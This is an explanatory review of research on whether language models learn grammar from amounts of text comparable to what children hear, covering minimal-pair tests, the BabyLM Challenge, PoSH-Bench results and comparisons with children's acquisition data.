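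Some of this instability may come from random sampling. At default settings, a chatbot usually picks each word at random, with more probable words more likely to come up. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.87 every time, its answer will differ from the previous one in about 23 per cent of cases (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Dentella and colleagues estimated the rate at between 18 and 26 per cent. So the models may have been consistently uncertain, which is still a weakness, but a different one from applying a rule on one occasion and not on the next.

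Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested models on the same material in a different way. They objected that asking whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means, so a model that didn't know the term would fail however well it had learned English. For each sentence, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100 per cent on everything except nested clauses, where people had scored only 47.1 per cent in the original experiment.

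They also repeated the question in the form people had seen, with "C" for a correct sentence and "N" for an incorrect one. Text-davinci-003 lost its bias towards "yes" but stayed near chance. It could therefore favour the right sentence in nearly every kind of pair and still fail when asked whether a single sentence was grammatical. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants, so this failure was not a permanent limit of language models.

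The human results raise doubts about the answer key too. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" counted as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences of that type. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports a similar problem with seven sentences from a later study by Dentella and others, who had decided the correct answers without asking any speakers. When asked, speakers disagreed with the key on six of the seven sentences and agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five.

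Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argue in *Reply to Hu et al* that the reanalysis replaced the original task with an easier one, because people had judged single sentences whereas the models only had to rank two. The tasks do differ. A listener may be able to tell which of two pianos is better tuned but not whether either is in tune. But this doesn't make the harder task the right measure of grammar. Two-year-olds can't reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical, yet few linguists would conclude that they know no grammar.

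### Why a probable sentence may be ungrammatical

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to sentences is an imperfect test of its grammar, because many things besides grammar affect them. A model could reasonably give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

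In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues work out when probability is nevertheless a guide to grammar. They imagine a speaker who chooses a message and then expresses it, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a sentence s is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message and g records whether the speaker expressed it grammatically. If errors are rare, nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability comes from a single message. Its ungrammatical partner requires the same message and a slip:

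- log P(grammatical version) ≈ log P(m)
- log P(ungrammatical version) ≈ log P(m) + log P(slip)

The two sentences in a minimal pair convey the same message, but one contains a grammatical error. Subtracting one sentence's log probability under the model from the other's cancels the effect of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. A minimal pair can therefore isolate grammar even though probability and grammaticality are different.

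Their example is about moons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 1 in 1,000 for a message about one moon, 1 in 1,000,000 for a message about several moons, and 1 in 100 for the relevant slip.

| Sentence | Most likely message | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges. | One moon | 1 in 1,000 |
| The moon emerge. (ungrammatical) | One moon, with a slip | 1 in 100,000 |
| The moons emerge. | Several moons | 1 in 1,000,000 |

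The sentences in a good minimal pair have to match in meaning as well as in wording. Consider an ungrammatical sentence that differs by a single letter from a grammatical one about several moons, but doesn't match it in meaning. The ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable, and GPT-2 also ranked it higher. A careless researcher might treat the two as a minimal pair and count the model's preference as a failure of grammar.

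Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As they had predicted, when one sentence was more probable, the other tended to be too. The difference in probability between the two sentences also tracked the difference in how acceptable people found them. Under the theory, that match should be closest when the two sentences are most alike in meaning, which was true in English but not clearly so in Chinese.

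The theory also predicts that probability will be bad at sorting sentences that don't come in pairs. To check, the researchers pooled the sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical one scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. They tried several corrections for length and word frequency. One of them, for a sentence of N words, was:

score = (1/N) × Σ [log P(word | context) − log P(word)]

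This measures how much the context raises the probability of each word above its usual level, so a sentence no longer scores lower just because it contains rare words. Even with such corrections, the grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent in minimal pairs. That gap is smaller than claims of poor separation might suggest.

No threshold of raw probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although Leivada and colleagues argued that one should exist if probability reflects grammaticality. The probabilities of all sentences add up to one, so only a finite number of sentences can lie above any given level greater than zero. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must lie below that level, and some must be less probable than some ungrammatical ones.

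The missing threshold is therefore not evidence that a model lacks grammar. The theory doesn't prove that a model has grammar either, since any system that had learned the probabilities accurately would behave as predicted, whatever its internal workings. A high score on well-matched pairs shows that a model is sensitive to a grammatical contrast. Finding out what produces that sensitivity takes other methods, such as changing the model's internal activity.

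### "The" and "a" in children's conversations

In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) compare models with what children say, instead of using judgements and pairs. They used recorded conversations between 12 British children, aged two to three, and their mothers. Wherever a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, they gave each of 45 models the conversation so far and the child's utterance with that word left blank, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "the" and "a".

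The first measure, which concerns form, is the share of a child's nouns that occur with both "the" and "a". English speakers can put either word before almost any singular noun, but children may have memorized phrases such as "the bathroom" and "a bath". The share for young children is usually only 20 to 40 per cent, which some have taken as a sign of memorization.

A low figure is to be expected even from a speaker who has mastered the rule. In a large collection of American English, nouns take their favourite of the two words about 82 per cent of the time. If a noun occurs k times, its chance of appearing with both words is then:

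1 − 0.82ᵏ − 0.18ᵏ

The chance that a noun appears with both "a" and "the" is zero if it occurs once, 30 per cent if it occurs twice and 86 per cent if it occurs ten times. Most nouns in a conversation are rare, so the overall figure is low. Vázquez Martínez and Yang predicted 24.2 per cent for these children, assuming that they combine articles and nouns freely, and the actual figure was 25.1 per cent. The test can also give a negative result, and Yang had earlier used it to reject the idea that the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky combined signs by a productive rule.

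The second measure is about use, and counts how often children switch between "the" and "a" when they repeat a noun their mother has just used. When one mother offered to make a gate, her child replied "Found a gate", keeping the same article. When another asked "Have you ever had an itch?", her child switched, answering "That's the itch over there." Either article would be grammatical in each reply, but only one suits the conversation. Adults talking to each other switched 21.5 per cent of the time and the children 22.6 per cent.

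A model passed a test of form if its results did not differ significantly from the predicted figure, and a test of use if they did not differ significantly from the adult rate. The table gives a selection.

| Speaker or model | Training text | Nouns with both words: actual (predicted) | Switching rate | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | About 10 to 20 million words heard | 0.251 (0.242) | 0.226 | Both |
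| ltg-bert-bnc | 100 million words | 0.314 (0.287) | 0.225 | Both |
| roberta-base | 30 billion words | 0.323 (0.292) | 0.239 | Both |
| t5-base | 156 billion words | 0.347 (0.304) | 0.239 | Use only |
| A BabyLM version of GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 0.314 (0.288) | 0.247 | Form only |
| ltgbert-10m-2024 | 10 million words | 0.287 (0.280) | 0.433 | Form only |
| GPT-2 | About 8 billion tokens | 0.349 (0.305) | 0.252 | Neither |

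Thirty models passed the test of form, although four did so only because they chose "a" almost every time. Three passed the test of use, and only ltg-bert-bnc and roberta-base passed both. No model trained on 10 million words passed the test of use, but the best of them had a switching rate of 0.257, about the same as GPT-2's. Others did much worse, and the one in the table switched nearly twice as often as the children, which suggests that its choices depended little on what the mother had just said.

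The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Another model with the same design as ltg-bert-bnc was trained on the same amount of text, but from the BabyLM collection instead of the British National Corpus. Its switching rate was 0.314. The BabyLM collection even contained the children's conversations used in the test, which neither of the successful models was trained on.

The study is better evidence about the clear failures than about the successes. With only 12 children, a small difference can separate a pass from a fail. Roberta-base passed at 0.239 and the BabyLM version of GPT-BERT failed at 0.247, even though GPT-BERT chose the same word as the child more often (89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 for roberta-base). The switching rate is also an average, so a program that switched at random 22 per cent of the time would pass without understanding the conversation.

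Both successful models are masked models, which learn by predicting missing words from the words on either side. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, question whether such models are suitable for studying how children learn, because children learn to produce sentences and masked models don't. Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so their results don't show how today's leading models would do.

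### Criteria for competence

Each testing method is based on a different idea of what a competent speaker can do, and a model can meet one criterion but not another.

| Criterion | What would count as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to grammar (Hu and colleagues, 2024) | Giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability in pairs matched for meaning | Shows a preference, not how the model produces it |
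| Explicit judgement (Dentella and colleagues) | Correct and stable answers about single sentences | Also requires knowing what "grammatical" means, which young children don't |
| Productive use (Vázquez Martínez and Yang) | Combining words as freely as a general rule would predict | A model that nearly always picks the same word can pass |
| Appropriate use (Vázquez Martínez and Yang) | Switching between "the" and "a" as often as adults do in conversation | An average rate doesn't show that the switches come in the right places |
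| A distinct mechanism for grammar (Hanna and colleagues) | Circuits for grammatical tasks that resemble each other more than they resemble other circuits | A model might know grammar without storing it this way |
| Functional competence (Mahowald and colleagues) | Reliable reasoning, world knowledge, tracking of situations and social understanding | Failures may have little to do with language |
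| Competence in the generative sense (Katzir) | Knowledge of grammar that is distinct from what is likely or easy to process | Linguists disagree about what would reveal it in a model |

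## What a comparison between a model and a child can show

Even if a text-only model met all of these criteria, the implications for children would be unclear. People have drawn at least four conclusions from the success of language models, and each needs different evidence.

### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | What a success would show | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
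| Learnable in principle: text alone can teach a language | At least one kind of learner can do it | This learner didn't do it with this text |
| Learnable from a child's amount: as many words of text as a child hears are enough | That many words contain enough evidence for a learner with the model's biases | Very little, unless the model had everything else a child has |
| Same knowledge: the model ends up knowing what a speaker knows | The two agree wherever researchers have compared them | The two differ, if the test was fair to both |
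| Same means: the model learns the way a child does | The two make similar mistakes in a similar order, so a shared method is more likely | The model is a poor theory of how children learn, though it may still have learned the language |

One good success is enough to show that a language is learnable, but a failure doesn't show that it is unlearnable, because another learner might do better. A claim that a model matches human speakers can be refuted by one clear difference that can't be explained as a lapse. Agreement can't prove the claim, since the model could agree with speakers on a thousand sentences and differ on the next.

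A model could also learn English from as many words as a child hears, but by a method no child uses. *Assessing the Linguistic Productivity of Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the success of general-purpose learners doesn't show that people learn the same way. Their success does mean, though, that linguists may not need to assume inborn knowledge of grammar.

Much of the dispute over Piantadosi's paper arises because people move between these claims. Millière thinks language models undermine the strongest generative claim, that nobody could learn grammar from exposure alone, even in principle. But he calls it "somewhat premature" to say that the models refute Chomsky's whole approach, because the evidence from models trained on about as much language as a child receives is still tentative.

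### Why a handicapped model's success is informative

In the thirteenth century, the emperor Frederick II reportedly had infants brought up without hearing any language, to find out which one they would speak. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, point out that researchers can do to a model what nobody should do to a child. Their method is ablation, which means removing something from the learner or its input and seeing whether it still learns:

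1. Choose the knowledge to test, such as noticing the mistake in "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl live".
2. Choose an advantage that learners might need in order to acquire it, such as having heard other sentences with clauses nested this deeply.
3. Delete every such sentence from the training text.
4. Train a model on what is left and test it.

Something counts as an advantage if it makes success more likely, other things being equal:

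P(success | with the advantage) > P(success | without it)

If a model succeeds without seeing sentences of a certain kind, and it had no other advantage over children, then children don't need to hear such sentences either. This holds even though the model couldn't see or talk to anyone, since those abilities could only have helped it.

A model's failure is much harder to interpret than its success. The deleted sentences may have been essential, or a child might have managed without them by using sight or conversation. A failure would be informative if the model had every advantage that children have. In practice, researchers learn more from successes, because removing text from a model's training data is far easier than giving the model those advantages.

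This reasoning depends on two assumptions. One is that the model has no innate advantage over a child. Warstadt and Bowman define a learner's innate advantage as the probability that it ends up with an acceptable grammar, given the environments it might typically grow up in. If 100 environments were equally likely and a learner succeeded in 90 of them, its innate advantage would be 0.9. They admit that nobody can measure this in practice for people or models, and argue only that an untrained network probably favours human-like grammars less than a newborn does.

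The other assumption is that an extra ability never hurts. This is reasonable for sight, but less certain for memory. Warstadt and Bowman list a large working memory among the models' advantages, but Kallini and Potts suspect that a smaller one would make models favour more human-like languages.

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) object that how much a model's success shows depends on the quality of the test. In BLiMP, six of the 67 types of sentence pair test whether verbs agree with their subjects, and in all six the subject is the first noun. A model could therefore pass by always making the verb agree with the first noun, which is not a rule of English.

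Researchers trained two very simple programs on the same child-directed speech that another team had used for BabyBERTa, a small Transformer. The programs track sequences of at most five items, one using words and the other using parts of speech. On 11 of the 23 tests in Zorro, a set of grammar tests with simple vocabulary, at least one of the simple programs beat BabyBERTa. BabyBERTa still had the best average, at 79 per cent compared with 63 and 58 for the simple programs. A good score on many of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, though this doesn't show that BabyBERTa used shortcuts.

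### What each learner has that the other lacks

The following are the main advantages that models have over children.

| Advantage | How it helps | Whether researchers can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Rare patterns turn up more often | Yes, by using child-scale data |
| Repeated passes | The model can learn more from the same sentence each time | Yes, by allowing only one pass |
| Ready-made word units | Spaces and tokens mark boundaries that a child has to find in a stream of sound | Partly, by training on single letters or on audio |
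| Edited prose | Sentences are complete, and punctuation shows where they end | Yes, by using unpunctuated transcripts of speech |

Their handicaps are harder to remedy.

| Handicap | What a child has instead |
|---|---|
| No senses | Sights, sounds, smells and touch, and the rhythm and melody of speech |
| No partner | People who respond to what the child says and does |
| No aims | Reasons to talk, such as wanting a biscuit |

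It is disputed whether repeated passes through the training text give a model an unfair advantage over a child. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge at first allowed any number of passes, arguing that people remember what they have heard and can go on learning from it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* objects that they gave no evidence for this substantial assumption about how children learn. It would be safer to treat repeated passes as an unfair advantage and check whether a model can do without them.

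Ready-made units may also be a handicap. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that tokens are usually fragments with no basis in linguistic structure. A model that receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics" doesn't have to find where the word begins, but those pieces don't match the word's meaningful parts.

A model's lack of aims matters because it changes what counts as learning well. Training rewards the model for predicting whatever comes next. Warstadt and Bowman suggest that children have an incentive to learn grammar because it helps them communicate and so get what they want.

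### An invented result

Suppose researchers train a small Transformer from scratch on 30 million words of transcribed talk from homes with young children, going through the text five times. Before training, they delete every question like "Is the girl who can swim tired?", the kind that distinguishes the structural rule from the linear one. They then give the model 1,000 pairs such as "Is the girl who can swim tired?" and "Can the girl who swim is tired?", and it prefers the correct question 93 per cent of the time. Five-year-olds choose correctly 95 per cent of the time.

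The researchers should check for shortcuts before drawing any conclusion. The wrong question contains "who swim", an unlikely pair of words whatever the rule for questions. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kam and others in which a program that tracked only neighbouring words chose the right question about as well as the neural networks of the time. If such a program scored 90 per cent on the invented pairs, the model's score of 93 would mean very little. Suppose instead that the program scores 51 per cent.

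The result supports the claim that this rule is learnable from text in principle, even without direct examples. It also partly supports the claim that a child's amount of text is enough, since 30 million words is within the range for a five-year-old. But the model made five passes through the text, which amounts to 150 million words, and the transcripts had spaces and punctuation. The researchers should train the model again with one pass and no punctuation. A score of 91 per cent would make the case much stronger. It would also be evidence against the premise that a learner needs biases specific to language to learn this rule, provided the network had no such biases.

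The result would not show that children lack an inborn preference for the structural rule. Warstadt and Bowman stress that children may have such a bias even if they could learn the rule without it, because a learner born with useful knowledge has a head start over one who has to acquire it.

A similar score also would not show that the model knows what a child knows, because the test covers a single rule and similar averages can come from different mistakes. For example, the children's errors might be scattered across the test, while the model gets nearly every sentence with "has" wrong. Nor does the score show whether the model and the children learned in the same way.

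If the second model scored only 60 per cent, that wouldn't prove that children need an inborn rule, because children also hear tone of voice and can see who is tired. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) suggests a useful further test of whether the constraint that linguists have proposed helps. If the researchers built in a preference for structural rules and the score rose to 93 per cent, they would have some evidence that such a preference could make up for what the text lacks. They would still need to find out whether sight or conversation could too.

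### One childhood, or evolution as well

Supporters of language models answer the complaint about data by pointing out that a model starts with random parameters, whereas a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, so perhaps a model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) observes that comparisons between neural networks and people often leave out evolution and brain development.

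The analogy is a good reason not to treat the gap in word counts as a direct measure of how well the two learn, but it doesn't account for what the extra words contain. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) point out that nobody is born knowing a particular language, while ChatGPT and similar systems have already learned several. If such a model picked up an English rule from a few examples, researchers couldn't tell whether a helpful bias let it learn the rule or it knew the rule already.

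If part of a model's training stands for evolution, then part of what the model learned stands for what is inborn in a child. Somebody who uses this analogy to excuse the trillion words of training text can't also cite the trained model as evidence that children are born with no knowledge of grammar.

A better stand-in for evolution would prepare a model to learn languages without showing it any. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich built one for *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026). They wrote a program that generates artificial sequences, each from a different set of randomly chosen rules, and trained a Transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion symbols of its output. Since the rules changed with every sequence, the model couldn't memorize them and could improve only by getting better at working out new rules from the sequence so far.

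They then held the model's parameters fixed and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages, one byte at a time. A byte is a unit of computer storage with 256 possible values, and an English letter takes up one. At first the model gave every value the same probability, which means a surprisal of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, the average surprisal had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is roughly 170,000 words. A child who hears a million words a month, Frank's upper limit, would hear that many in about five days.

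This shows that preparation without any language can make a learner much faster. It is weaker evidence about grammar, because a model can predict letters better by learning spellings and common words. The model also predicted DNA, music and recorded sound better than standard compression programs did, so its preparation was useful for much more than language. However, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their generator's settings based on how well the resulting models handled real languages. Their choices therefore built some information about language into the preparation, much as natural selection might have favoured brains that learned language well.

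### Proof of concept or working model

Warstadt and Bowman mostly want to use models as proofs of concept, which show that something can be learned under poor conditions. The other approach, reverse engineering, is to build a learner as much like a child as possible and then change one thing at a time. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) recommends this to find out which parts of a child's situation make learning efficient.

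A model used as a proof of concept can be very unlike a child, as long as the differences put it at a disadvantage. A working model of a child has to be similar in the respects that matter, and researchers don't yet know which those are. Adding a camera, for example, makes a model more like a child, but that model can't show that text alone is enough.

Millière describes a modest version of the second use. A model can supply a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something could happen within plausible limits, which psychologists can then test on children. For example, English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". In 2024 Leong and Linzen altered the training text of small models to find out where such exceptions might come from. How often a verb appeared in the passive affected the models' preferences but didn't fully explain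 them. The experiment gives psychologists a reason to test whether children use the same clue.

Differences between models and people can be useful too. Adults usually find it harder than children to learn a new language. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that models late in training are much more adaptable than human adults. This is good evidence that experience with a first language doesn't inevitably make later languages harder to learn, but only weak evidence that an inborn mechanism causes the difficulty in people, because models and people differ in so many other ways.

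The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that models can reveal much about how people process language. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would learn a great deal from examining such aliens. Futrell and Mahowald expect different systems to arrive at similar solutions to the same hard problem, as artificial networks and the human visual system sometimes have. Resnik thinks this is less likely for language, because language breaks down into very different subproblems. They disagree about how often such convergence happens, and only comparing the mechanisms can settle that.

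### Text as a record of other people's experience

The people who wrote a model's training text had bodies and friends, so the text is not entirely ungrounded. A model has never touched an otter, but its training data may include hundreds of descriptions by people who have. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contrasts people, who have needs and desires in a physical and social world, with models that "mostly observe and model data produced by others".

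Training on text alone is only a partial ablation of experience, because it removes direct experience but leaves many of the results of other people's. If a text-only model learns that otters are slippery, this shows that a learner can acquire the fact second-hand, but someone may still have had to touch an otter for the fact to get into the language. To test how much a model depends on such reports, researchers could delete every description of how animals look and feel from the training text, and then see what the model could still work out.

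Transcripts of talk with toddlers contain fewer reports of this kind. A parent who says "Put that one in there" leaves out what the child can already see. A model trained on the transcript gets the same words as the child but much less information. This is another reason not to make too much of the model's failures. Ordinary internet text is more explicit, though Futrell and Mahowald point out that it also includes a lot of informal conversation.

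A record also contains only what somebody thought worth recording. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) examines which kinds of knowledge a learner can extract from large bodies of text and images, and which require actively seeking the truth. A child who wonders whether a toy still squeaks underwater can test it in the bath, but a text-only model can learn the answer only if the text it receives contains enough evidence from other people's experience.

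### Why commercial models cannot settle the question

The chatbots most people know no longer learn from text alone. Developers also train many of them on images, and nearly all of them on human feedback. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual feedback procedure, in which a second program learns from people's rankings of the model's answers and then supplies the scores that guide the model's training.

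The rankings contain information about what people want from a conversation, much of which may not be in the original text. Frank calls this "interaction training" and thinks it probably explains why products like ChatGPT respond so appropriately. This training is still very different from growing up among people. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) contrasts the training's artificial reward with the constant interaction children have with other speakers.

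When a commercial model uses language well, nobody can tell how much of that ability came from text. Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't work it out afterwards. A model's failures don't show how much text contributes either, because even a model trained on pictures and feedback lacks most of what a child has.

Researchers therefore need models whose training they control. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small one at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity. With such models, researchers can test one factor at a time. To find out whether pictures help, for instance, they can train the same network on the same transcripts with and without pictures, and repeat this from several random starting points to rule out chance.

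## Whether a child's amount of text is enough to learn grammar

Researchers have trained hundreds of models on child-scale data since 2023. The best score within a few points of people on broad collections of minimal pairs, but they do much worse on some of the rules central to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Many of these models are entries to the BabyLM Challenge. Teams can use the organizers' text or put together their own, as long as they stay within the limit of 10 million or 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list the sources of the larger set, in round numbers:

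| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children | 29 million |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 26 million |
| Film subtitles | 20 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 million |
| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 8 million |
| Conversations from the Switchboard corpus | 1 million |

About 58 per cent of the set is speech, if subtitles count. Another 15 million words come from an encyclopedia, which few five-year-olds hear, so the set resembles a child's input more in size than in kind. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that it also contained racist and sexualized sentences, which the organizers tried to remove for the 2026 round.

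The challenge's main test of grammar is BLiMP, the collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. Twenty paid judges each saw 335 pairs, and individual judges chose the expected sentence 88.6 per cent of the time. Pooling their choices raises the figure to 96 per cent, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the more accurate human baseline.

For 2023 and 2024, the table gives the highest BLiMP scores among the leading entries, taken from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). For 2025, it gives the scores that Bazin and colleagues report for the models that won on language tasks.

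| Round | Passes through the text | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No limit | 80% | 86% |
| 2024 | No limit | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| 2025 | About ten | 71% | 77% |

For comparison, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84 per cent in 2023. A small model can therefore match a very large one on BLiMP. This is impressive, but it also suggests that BLiMP misses much of what models learn from the extra text.

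The early winners processed far more words than a child does. The 2023 winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, about 45 billion words in total, and its smaller version went through 10 million words more than 2,000 times. The organizers introduced the limit in 2025 partly because they considered so much repetition implausible as a model of childhood. The winners' scores were about ten points lower that year. The limit may not explain the whole drop, since the organizers also rewrote the evaluation software and the winning designs were different.

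Word limits don't control what the words contain, either. The 2024 BabyLM winner trained on 100 million words, a third from the BabyLM set, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model that had learned from far more text. Only about 19 per cent of the mixture was transcribed speech.

The published figures for 2026 come from individual teams. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75 per cent on 6 May, before the deadline. It also reports 85.97 per cent for a model trained on 100 million words of French and tested on pairs in Quebec French, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the tests are different. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a model scored 72.3 per cent on BLiMP, against 65.2 for the organizers' GPT-2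 baseline, which placed it eighth among 127 entries.

In 2023 the organizers thought human-level results were likely "within the next few years", but no published score from these rounds has yet reached the human baseline. The organizers also argued that scores so close to people's reflected real grammatical generalizations, because BLiMP uses the kind of contrast linguists invented to reveal such knowledge.

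More text helps less than one might expect. The best 2024 model scored only five points higher when trained on ten times as many words. Bazin and colleagues cite a series of models trained on Wikipedia that scored 59 per cent on BLiMP after a million words, 73 after 10 million and 80 after 100 million. Most of the learning that BLiMP measures seems to happen early, and the rest may be harder to learn.

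### What PoSH-Bench tests

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test only rules that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. It has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
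| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't relate to, such as the phrase beginning with "after" in the second row. Binding concerns what words like "herself" can refer to. In the example, "himself" can't refer to the boy, because the boy belongs to a different clause.

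The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, three times at each size. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech. Before training on those sets, they removed the direct evidence, meaning sentences that would tell a learner outright which rule is correct:

- For questions, they removed any with a relative clause attached to the subject, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?"
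- For binding, they removed any sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word ending in "-self" or "-selves".

These sentences made up 0.22 and 0.067 per cent of the text. The filter was deliberately too broad, so it also caught many sentences that contained no direct evidence. The researchers then read 1,000 of the most likely remaining sentences of each kind. They found six with direct evidence about binding and none with direct evidence about questions. The other two phenomena had no comparable direct evidence to remove.

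### How the models did

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The first column is for a 5-gram model, a simple program that predicts each word from the four before it.

| Phenomenon | 5-gram, 10 million | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million, unfiltered | Original GPT-2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
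| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Yes/no questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 98.8 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 99.7 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 | 91.6 |
| Average | 60.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 96.4 |

GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, is included as a reference. The researchers asked it which of two sentences was grammatical, rather than comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Its results suggest that the answer key is sound, but they don't show what a model can learn from text alone. The original GPT-2 is more useful for that because it learned only by predicting text, although it was trained on 40 gigabytes of it.

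As Yang and colleagues emphasize, the model trained on 10 million words did better than chance on all four phenomena, but a small advantage is enough for that. A model that always chose correctly on 11.4 per cent of the question pairs and chose at random on the rest would score 55.7 per cent on average (0.114 + 0.886 ÷ 2 = 0.557). With 1,500 pairs, a statistical test can easily detect an advantage that small.

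The 5-gram model's results are another reason for caution. Trained on 10 million words, it did better than the Transformer on questions and almost as well on "wanna". It can't represent a main clause or skip over a relative clause, so it must have used other cues. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is only five words long, and a model could reject it simply because "who" rarely occurs with "laugh", a verb that takes no object. The Transformer might have rejected it for the same reason.

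On islands and binding, the Transformer did better than the 5-gram model and improved as it got more text. But the averages conceal large differences between types of sentence. These are the scores for the model trained on 50 million filtered words:

| Type | Example of a grammatical sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Island after words like "after" | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | 91.3% |
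| Island after "whether" | What did the girl see that he likes? | 83.7% |
| Island inside a noun phrase | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | 41.6% |
| Binding within a clause | The boy said the girl likes herself. | 79.9% |
| Binding with a possessive | The boy said the girl's dad likes himself. | 50.3% |

In both binding examples, matching the "-self" word to the nearest noun would give the right answer. The model could therefore have scored 79.9 per cent without learning anything about clauses, and the 50.3 per cent shows that it hadn't reliably learned even the simpler rule.

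The study's best result is for islands after words like "after". But Yang and colleagues note that a team led by Chi-Yun Chang used stricter tests in 2025 and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had not learned this kind of island or the "whether" kind.

### Why questions are so hard

The models' scores on yes/no questions fell slightly as the amount of text grew. Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the models did little better when Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence back in another version of the text at its natural rate, 0.22 per cent of sentences. In the 50-million-word set, that was roughly 14,500 sentences, although not all of them were informative. The score was 54.1 per cent with these sentences and 53.8 per cent without them.

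This result is a problem for both sides. According to the traditional argument, the difficulty is that informative examples are scarce, but these models did no better when they had thousands. The result also weakens the case for general-purpose learners, since the models had the evidence and did not use it.

The test sentences may partly explain the poor results. "The man who did read the book" uses an emphatic "did" that people seldom need, so a model may assign the correct question a low probability for reasons unrelated to question formation. The original GPT-2 still scored 78.7 per cent, so the unusual wording doesn't make the test impossible.

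Children's results are very different. Yang and colleagues collected these figures from earlier experiments:

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½ years) | 89.4% (6 to 6½ years) |
| Island after words like "after" | 67% (3 years) | 78% (4 years) |
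| Island inside a noun phrase | 55.3% (3 to 4 years) | 92.5% (4 to 5 years) |

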